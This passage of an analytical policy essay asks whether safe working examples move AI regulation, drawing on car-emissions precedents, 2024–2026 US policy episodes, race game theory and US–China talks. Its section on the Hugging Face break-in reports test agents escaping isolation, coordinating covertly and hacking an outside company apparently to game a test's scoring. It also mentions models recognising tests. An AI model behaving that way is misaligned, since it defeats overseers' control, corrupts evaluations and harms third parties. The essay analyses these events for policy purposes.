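All four industries ended up with a rule, so we can't tell from them how often a working example fails to lead to one. A rule can also take decades to follow. GM sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, but the United States did not require them in all new cars until the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave compare car safety and emissions regulation and argue that how officials implement a technology-forcing rule strongly affects whether the technology spreads.

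It is also unclear from these cases whether working examples led to regulation or the prospect of regulation led companies to build them. Honda worked on its engine partly because it expected buyers to want cleaner cars, and the prospect of regulation was one reason to expect that. DuPont resumed its research when limits looked likely. If companies build working examples because they expect a rule, the examples will often appear just before the rule even if they had no influence on legislators.

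The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. An exhaust test measures emissions in grams per mile, which a regulator can compare with a limit, and rivals can repeat the test. Volkswagen still cheated by programming its diesel cars to recognise official tests and reduce their emissions only then, as American regulators exposed in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can become able to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

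A clean engine also remained proof that the 1975 limits were achievable as long as those limits stayed the same. AI developers keep making more capable systems, and a design that is safe at one level of capability may not be safe at the next. A proof of feasibility for the frontier models of 2027 could be out of date by 2029, possibly before a legislature finished writing the law it was meant to support.

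In one respect, showing feasibility may move regulators more easily in AI than it did in the car industry. Honda's success did not prevent the delay of 1973, largely because Honda could not build enough engines to replace Detroit's. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and serve as many users as its computing power allows, so a single safe and competitive system could meet much more of the demand than Honda's engine did. Regulators would still have to decide whether they wanted one company to meet that demand.

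## What has moved governments on AI since 2023

Governments' decisions about AI since 2023 test Bengio's prediction more directly than decisions about car exhausts or medicines do, though the AI decisions are few and mostly American. Officials might have acted because a model could do something alarming, because an AI system had caused harm, because voters wanted action, or because someone had shown that safety was achievable. Bengio's prediction depends on the last of these making a difference.

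### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to state that it had taken reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance", which critics called too demanding. A developer can show care by describing its precautions, whereas assurance is closer to a claim about what the model will do.

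No AI system had caused a catastrophe by then, and the bill's stated concern was models more advanced than any known to exist. Supporters such as Bengio and Hinton based their arguments on where capabilities seemed to be heading. The bill's passage therefore fits the first explanation if "alarming capability" includes capability that people only expected.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that it would impose strict rules on large models even when they did something trivial. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any state law to rest on "empirical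 evidence and science".

Newsom wanted evidence about which systems threaten people and in which settings, and a working example of a safe frontier model would not have supplied it. He did not say that companies would be unable to comply. He may also have had reasons he did not state. OpenAI and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill, and he began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. If he was worried about driving them away, a system that was both safe and competitive might have reassured him a little.

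The next large change in American policy came from the election of a president who disliked regulation, and had little to do with evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

### Mythos and the shrinking order

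In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

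Within weeks, White House officials were considering an order that would make developers give the government access to new models before release. Some also wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, people familiar with the talks told Mitchell (*Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, 2026). On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models should be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Bengio had asked senators for much the same thing in 2023.

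Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft no longer required government approval. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had meanwhile posted that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

According to Mitchell's sources, officials were briefly interested in compulsory review because they had become more aware of what models like Mythos could do and feared AI-enabled cyberattacks before the midterm elections. There may have been another motive. An industry source told The Daily Signal (*Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026) that talk of vetting had made Democrats more willing to negotiate over the federal framework with which Trump wanted to override state AI laws.

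Mythos probably does not explain everything that happened that spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites one source as saying that officials were already working on a framework for testing AI used by government bodies before Anthropic's announcement.

Trump was due to sign the softened order on 21 May with technology executives present. He called off the signing hours beforehand, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks feared the voluntary review would work as a licence in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly called Trump, but Musk and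 Meta, Zuckerberg's company, said the two men had spoken to him only after he made his decision.

Officials had already dropped the idea of mandatory testing about two weeks before the cancellation. Görgen (2026) points out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft on Trump's desk was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. Trump's fear of losing the lead was enough, for the moment, to stop even this voluntary measure, even though at least two of the leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had said they favoured it.

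Sacks had also argued on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. This is awkward for Bengio, since opponents can say that no rule is needed if companies show that they can handle a dangerous model responsibly. The obvious reply is that Anthropic's caution did not bind its competitors, just as Honda's clean engine did not reduce the exhaust from Fords. But politicians who dislike regulation may prefer Sacks's argument.

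Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs security agencies to use their classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

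Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the two versions of the order nearly identical, except that the access period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had won the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary while others were still trying to make it compulsory.

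The order covers models based on their hacking ability, because alarm about hacking prompted it. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its developers. The White House posted that it was not overseeing all new models, because that would be "government overreach" and would chill free speech and innovation.

An alarming capability thus led an administration that had built its AI policy on deregulation to set up a review process in about two months, though the administration still required nothing of developers. Ten days later, officials used compulsion, restricting Anthropic's Fable over a claimed jailbreak. That is also consistent with alarm at what a model could do, since nobody had reported any harm from it.

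### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

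Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

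The Act would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that the company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model would have no earnings from that year, so the Act might not cover it until it had been on sale for some time, unless regulators treated it as the same system as its predecessor.

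A power to shut systems down also falls short of a safety demonstration. The company would have to be able to switch the system off, but someone would first have to notice that the system was doing harm. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill, but it grew out of a draft they had released in June rather than in response to the break-in. The attack may still have helped it attract its 11 co-sponsors. Other proposals are easier to connect with the incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. It also lists one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced in September,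 that would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a safety agency.

Newsom's behaviour is the best evidence that incidents matter. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047 and asked for empirical evidence. In September 2026 he ordered experts to consider stronger rules, citing the Hugging Face attack, and by November he was publishing recommendations for compulsory testing throughout development. He still risked driving AI companies out of California, but the attack had provided empirical evidence of a kind that did not exist when he vetoed the bill.

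The incidents seem to have sped up a movement that was already under way. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, before any of them occurred. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that support among lawmakers for testing before release had been growing for several years. Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

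The two alarms also differed politically. The developer's own tests had indicated that Mythos was dangerous, and it had already restricted access to the model, so Sacks could say that the existing system was working. That argument became much harder to make after the break-in, because there was an outside victim and the developer had lost control of its own test. Even so, by the end of November the incidents had produced federal bills but no federal law.

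### The midterm elections and the money

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Some of the winners treated the result as a mandate on AI. Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

Exit polls give that reading some support. Crowell & Moring cite one in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centers. But the poll question combined two subjects, so a voter who was angry about a nearby data center would have answered yes even if they had never heard of a safety evaluation.

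CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed having a data center built in their community, but that data centers were not the most important issue. A separate CBS News analysis (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", driven largely by the economy and the cost of living. Democrats might have won similar majorities if AI had never come up.

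Two groups of political committees, both largely funded by people in the AI industry, spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

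NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that at least 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. It also reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. The difference in win rates, 85% against 59%, means little because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

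The clearest contest over AI regulation was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side. His defeat did not deter other legislators, since the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills appeared a month later. In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had also written prominent state AI laws, won seats in Congress.

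One of the first advertisements from Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, supported a Republican in Texas without directly mentioning AI. It referred instead to "promoting American technology investment" in the race with China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The group may have judged that defending AI would not win many votes.

The spending also bears on Bengio's prediction. In the car and ozone cases, a working example helped split the industry. The AI industry had already split, with Anthropic funding one side and OpenAI's president the other, although nobody had yet built a system that could pass a demanding safety requirement. A proof of feasibility might widen that split.

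### What the public says it wants

Several polls from 2026 found large majorities for testing or for something close to it.

| Poll | Who answered, and when | What they were asked, in paraphrase | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie California | Californians, spring 2026 | Should the government require testing of advanced AI models? | About three in four said yes | Jefferson Public Radio |
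| YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies | American voters, reported on 20 May 2026 | Should officials have to get early access to new models before release? | 82% in favour | Mitchell |
| Future of Life Institute | Republican voters, released on 22 May 2026 | Should the government test models before release to ensure they are safe? | 79% in favour | Kahn |
| The same poll | The same voters | Should it be able to block models that threaten national security? | 87% in favour | Kahn |
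| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters, November 2026 | Will AI do society more harm than good? | Two-thirds expected more harm | NDTV Profit |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so its figures call for some caution, although the other polls point the same way. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem in the largest surveys. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of only 0.6 percentage points for one poll of tens of thousands of voters. The wording of the questions matters far more, because few people will say no when asked whether the government should make sure a dangerous product is safe, especially if the question doesn't mention the cost.

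Gold reports that in September 2025 Gallup found 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security in place, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". That is impressive support given that the question named a drawback, but the drawback is vague and distant, and some people may regard slower development as a benefit. The question also combined AI safety with data security and did not mention testing or approval.

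Gallup's figure also can't show how much mentioning the drawback reduced support, because everyone heard the same question. A survey experiment could measure this by randomly dividing people into groups and asking all of them whether companies should have to show that a model is safe before release. The first group would hear about no drawbacks, the second would hear that the rule would delay useful medical tools by a year, and the third would hear that Chinese companies might take the lead. If support was 80% in the first group and 75% in the third, politicians could rely on it in an argument about China. If it was only 45% in the third, Trump's reason for cancelling the May order would look politically sound.

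Public opinion also doesn't explain the timing well. Gallup's 80% came seven months before Mythos, and three months after the poll Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He later cancelled an order on voluntary testing the day before the Future of Life Institute published its poll of Republican voters. The same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had urged him in an open letter to go further and require approval of powerful models before release. Majorities this large seem to have had little effect until something dramatic made people pay attention, and perhaps until politicians thought votes depended on it.

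Votes matter more for what may happen next. Lieu, whom House Democrats have chosen for a leadership post, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before January and is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Wiener proposes safety standards that outsiders would verify, and Senator Mark Warner wants a federal process for testing models. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, would ban superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

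The election has made it much easier to bring a mandate to the floor of Congress, but most bills still need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump, who objected in May, can veto a mandate that passes both chambers. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Whether evidence of safety has been tried

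Alarm at what models could do, or might soon do, best explains the passage of SB 1047, the May drafts and the June order. Incidents best explain the Kill Switch Act and Newsom's turn towards compulsory testing. Elections explain the repeal of Biden's order and the new Congress's ambitions, although voters were probably mostly concerned with other issues. These causes are hard to separate in 2026, because the incidents made the capabilities more believable and candidates could campaign on both.

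None of the episodes tested the fourth explanation, because no safe, competitive frontier system existed for officials to consider when deciding on a mandate. The episodes therefore aren't evidence that feasibility doesn't matter. They do show that governments can take up the subject without such a system, and even that a senior White House official can propose an FDA-style rule without first asking whether any company could comply.

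Feasibility may still have influenced which rules officials chose. In the June order, officials ask companies for access to a model, and the Kill Switch Act would require an off-switch and incident reports. Developers can already provide all of these. Legislators who want more have mostly proposed pauses and bans, which require no proof of safety while they last. Few have proposed a middle option, a demanding standard that a company could meet with effort. One plausible reason is that nobody can yet tell them what it would contain. Another is cost, since access and reporting are cheap and companies hardly object to them.

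A real test would require a working example to appear while the politics stayed roughly the same. If independent evaluators confirmed that a system like LawZero's was honest and nearly as capable as its rivals, observers could see whether officials who had opposed a mandate out of concern for the American lead changed their minds. Bengio's prediction implies that some would, but Sacks's reaction to Mythos suggests that others would congratulate the company and say the market had solved the problem.

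## Whether economic competition defeats the requirement

Trump cancelled the May 2026 signing because he feared a country that stops to check its AI would lose to one that does not. Companies have the same fear about each other. Game theorists have studied this kind of competition by working out what each competitor would do, given what the others are doing.

### A race in which the fastest team wins

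*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument in its simplest form. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

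A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are racing with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The model then gives these results:

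| Safety levels | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 90%, B 100% | 6% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Both 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A 50%, B 100% | 44% | 0.44 | 0.13 |

If both firms are completely safe, each wins half the time. If firm A cuts its safety to 90%, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, which more than makes up for the added risk. Firm B then has a reason to cut too, and they keep cutting until neither can gain by changing its safety level alone.

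To find that point, suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/µ. The cut also makes its own system riskier by *ε*, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. For A and B, *s* is one half.

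Both firms would be twice as well off if both were completely safe, but neither can achieve that alone. If B returns to complete safety while A stays at 50%, B halves its own payoff and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%, because A now wins seven times out of eight. So in this model, competition is a good excuse for a company not to slow down by itself, but not for a government to avoid making a rule that would cover everyone in the race.

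More rivals usually make disaster more likely. With five firms instead of two, the safety level falls to 20% and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Less enmity helps a great deal. If A and B each thought a rival's success half as good as their own, both would choose complete safety. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then gamble and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

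Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. In the two-firm example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each firm learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A firm that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to gamble. This is awkward for supporters of independent testing, since each company can learn from published test results how close its rivals are.

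### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about knowledge. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises steadily by itself. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's capability grows.

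If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a firm would slow down at least briefly even against a rival that never did, so the firms won't race forever. In between, they might race or might keep pace with the safety threshold, depending on what each expects of the other. They can sustain pacing if each believes the other would respond to any cheating it detects by racing forever. But they may also race because each expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down first, so it races, even though both firms would prefer to pace.

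Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm whose rival sees its new AI model only at deployment can build up a lead before the rival reacts. For intermediate risks, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough, and the longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the risk. With the profit figures from the same example and a constant risk, the formula gives a limit about one-seventh as long when the risk is 0.6 instead of 0.9 (in the formula's units). Firms that are only moderately worried about disaster therefore need to watch each other much more closely than firms that are very worried.

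The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about when teams choose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it knows only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so they can also use what they know to punish each other for speeding up. Real AI companies react to each other all the time, which is closer to the second model. That model supports rules that make companies disclose their internal models quickly.

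But the second model also assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and agree on the size of the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even parties trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A company that thinks the danger is small will race even if it can see its rivals clearly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model in which firms decide when to stop, finds that when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't see clearly whether the other has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition.

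### What a month of delay costs

The race argument depends on how much a safety demonstration would slow a developer down. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model has led for as long since. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

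A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of those seven weeks. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes a better one on 19 April. If only the first company has to wait for a review, it releases on 31 March and leads for 19 days instead of 49. If both have to wait, they release on 31 March and 19 May, and the first company still leads for 49 days. A fixed delay therefore postpones releases by a month but doesn't change who is ahead among firms under the same rule.

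Some reviews would take longer than others, and a company whose review took the full sixty days under the American AI Security Act could lose all of its time in the lead. This gives companies a reason to want predictable deadlines and to build models that are easy to assess.

The top place on Epoch AI's index may be worth less than the competition for it suggests. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 157.7, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. Few customers would switch suppliers over a difference the index can hardly measure.

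For competition between countries, the more relevant figure is how far the followers trail the leader. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the leading open-weight models in its data are Chinese, so this gap is a rough proxy for the American lead. The gap in hacking ability was wider, at 6–7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of the general lead and about a sixth of the lead in hacking.

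A company can work on its next model while officials review the current one, so a month-long review before release need not slow development, and the delay does not accumulate from one model to the next. If approval were required before training, the delays would add up. A company that trained four generations of model a year and stopped for 30 days before each would fall 120 days behind in the first year, roughly the entire American lead. Bengio's version of the requirement applies before full training as well as before release, so the race argument is much stronger against it than against a rule that covers only release. A company could reduce the delay by gathering its evidence during smaller training runs, as OpenAI did in August.

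A long review could also defeat its own purpose. If a company needed six months to demonstrate that a model was safe, and open-weight models kept their present lag, an open-weight model of similar general ability would be available about two months before the review ended. Nobody would have had to show that the open-weight model was safe, unless its developer's government required it.

### What compliance costs

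Delay may well cost more than the demonstration itself. If a new model would bring in an extra $12 billion a year, holding it back for 30 days would cost the company about $1 billion, twenty times the $50 million assumed earlier for the demonstration.

The best-known estimates of AI compliance costs come from the debate over the EU's AI Act and cover ordinary "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or lending. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5–9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposes approval before release, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's figures, replied that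 this estimate misused those figures, partly because it included costs that many companies already bore.

Neither figure can simply be scaled up to a frontier model. A frontier developer spreads the cost of one safety case over hundreds of millions of users, but it also has to show much more, and nobody can yet price the hardest parts because nobody knows how to do them. A cost estimate would be useful for the narrow demonstrations that are possible today, but it would be a guess for proof that a highly capable model will never deceive its developer.

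### What governments have done under this pressure

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Nobody in government has endorsed such a figure, but officials have repeatedly weakened or delayed milder rules when they thought their countries' companies might suffer.

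The European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems in 2026. The duties were due to apply on 2 August, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package to cut costs for business. It also said that the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were not ready.

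Both reasons were probably real. European leaders had worried for years about falling behind the United States and China, but even a government indifferent to competition would struggle to enforce a rule without a standard. The missing standards should worry supporters of safety demonstrations at least as much as the competition does, since it would be far harder to define what a frontier model must do to pass than to write a standard for hiring software. The EU gave way on rules that affect many European businesses. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which mostly affect a few American companies, and the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on schedule in August.

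China already requires something close to prior approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. By March 2025 the agency had registered 346 services.

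China's approval process has much of the form Bengio asks for, because the developer produces the evidence, there is a numerical pass mark, and an authority decides. The substance is very different, because the tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and other harmful speech, and a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Companies don't need approval for research, internal use, or services they don't offer to the Chinese public. The judges are officials of a one-party state rather than independent scientists.

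The Chinese rules still weaken one common version of the race argument, that a country which requires approval before release must fall hopelessly behind. Chinese developers stayed within about four months of the frontier despite such a requirement and restricted access to the best American chips. But this does not show that a country could impose a demanding test for catastrophic risk without falling further behind.

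### A rule that binds everyone

The usual reply to the race argument is that caution puts a company at a disadvantage only when some of its competitors can be less cautious. In the two-firm example, requiring complete safety of both A and B would double both payoffs. A company can therefore want such a rule out of self-interest, even if it isn't trying to keep newcomers out.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between a common rule and a race. He models three companies going through a "takeoff", the period from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served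 their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

Companies race both because each hopes to win the commercial prize and because each ignores most of the risk that its speed imposes on the others. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90% of the gap in risk disappears. The contest accounts for less of the gap if it is removed second, and its share averages 65% across the two orders.

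These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. The model also assumes that safety research makes steady progress while companies wait. If it made none, slower development could increase the danger, because people would live with risky systems for longer. A safety requirement has the same weakness, because the delay it causes helps only if somebody uses the time well.

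The same scenario includes a regime much like the one Bengio wants, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project guessed that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. That would be a large improvement, but no regulator of aircraft or nuclear reactors would accept a risk that high.

In Gan's model, if one company slows to the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and most of the benefit is lost. The White House Accord does not slow the race, because it commits companies to audits but sets no limit on speed. Even making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, five times the baseline, would reduce the risk only to about 54% if the companies kept racing. Audits would therefore achieve much more if a bad result could hold back any company's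 model.

Company leaders have begun to say publicly that they want to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect established firms.

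A company might support a safety rule to hold its competitors to the same standard or to keep new competitors out, so its motive is hard to tell from its lobbying. Its position on the rule's details is better evidence than its support for regulation in general, which commits it to nothing. A company that only wanted to avoid losing ground to less cautious competitors should accept a rule that is strictest for the largest developers and exempts small ones until their models become dangerous. It should also accept a pass mark that its own next model might fail.

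Even without a rule, companies might also gain from demonstrating safety if customers prefer systems they can trust. Suppose a bank could earn an extra $20 million a year by using the most capable AI agent, but the agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss. A less capable agent with a 0.5% chance would cut the bank's expected losses by $30 million a year, so the bank should choose it. Banks can't measure such probabilities themselves, but a demonstration that independent scientists accepted would give them a reason to pay for the safer product.

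This argument works well for some ordinary harms but poorly for catastrophes. The bank weighs its own gains and losses, so it has little reason to pay to protect strangers from a pathogen. Customers' preferences may therefore make agents more reliable without slowing the race to build more dangerous ones.

### Talks between the United States and China

The argument that competition forces a race is strongest for states, because a national rule can bind every company that sells in the country but not rival governments. Some theorists doubt that a race is inevitable even between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead both to choose the moratorium.

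The answer depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. In that model, a country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, and a country that races has a 0.85 chance of avoiding disaster. If a disaster is worth 0, racing to a certain victory is worth 0.85. If two equally matched countries both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 1 − *W*/2. Pausing together is therefore worth more than racing to a certain victory if *W* is below 0.3. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and pausing is worth only 0.5. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will therefore find a moratorium much less attractive than a government that expects the loser to do nearly as well as the winner.

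After a summit in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

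Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

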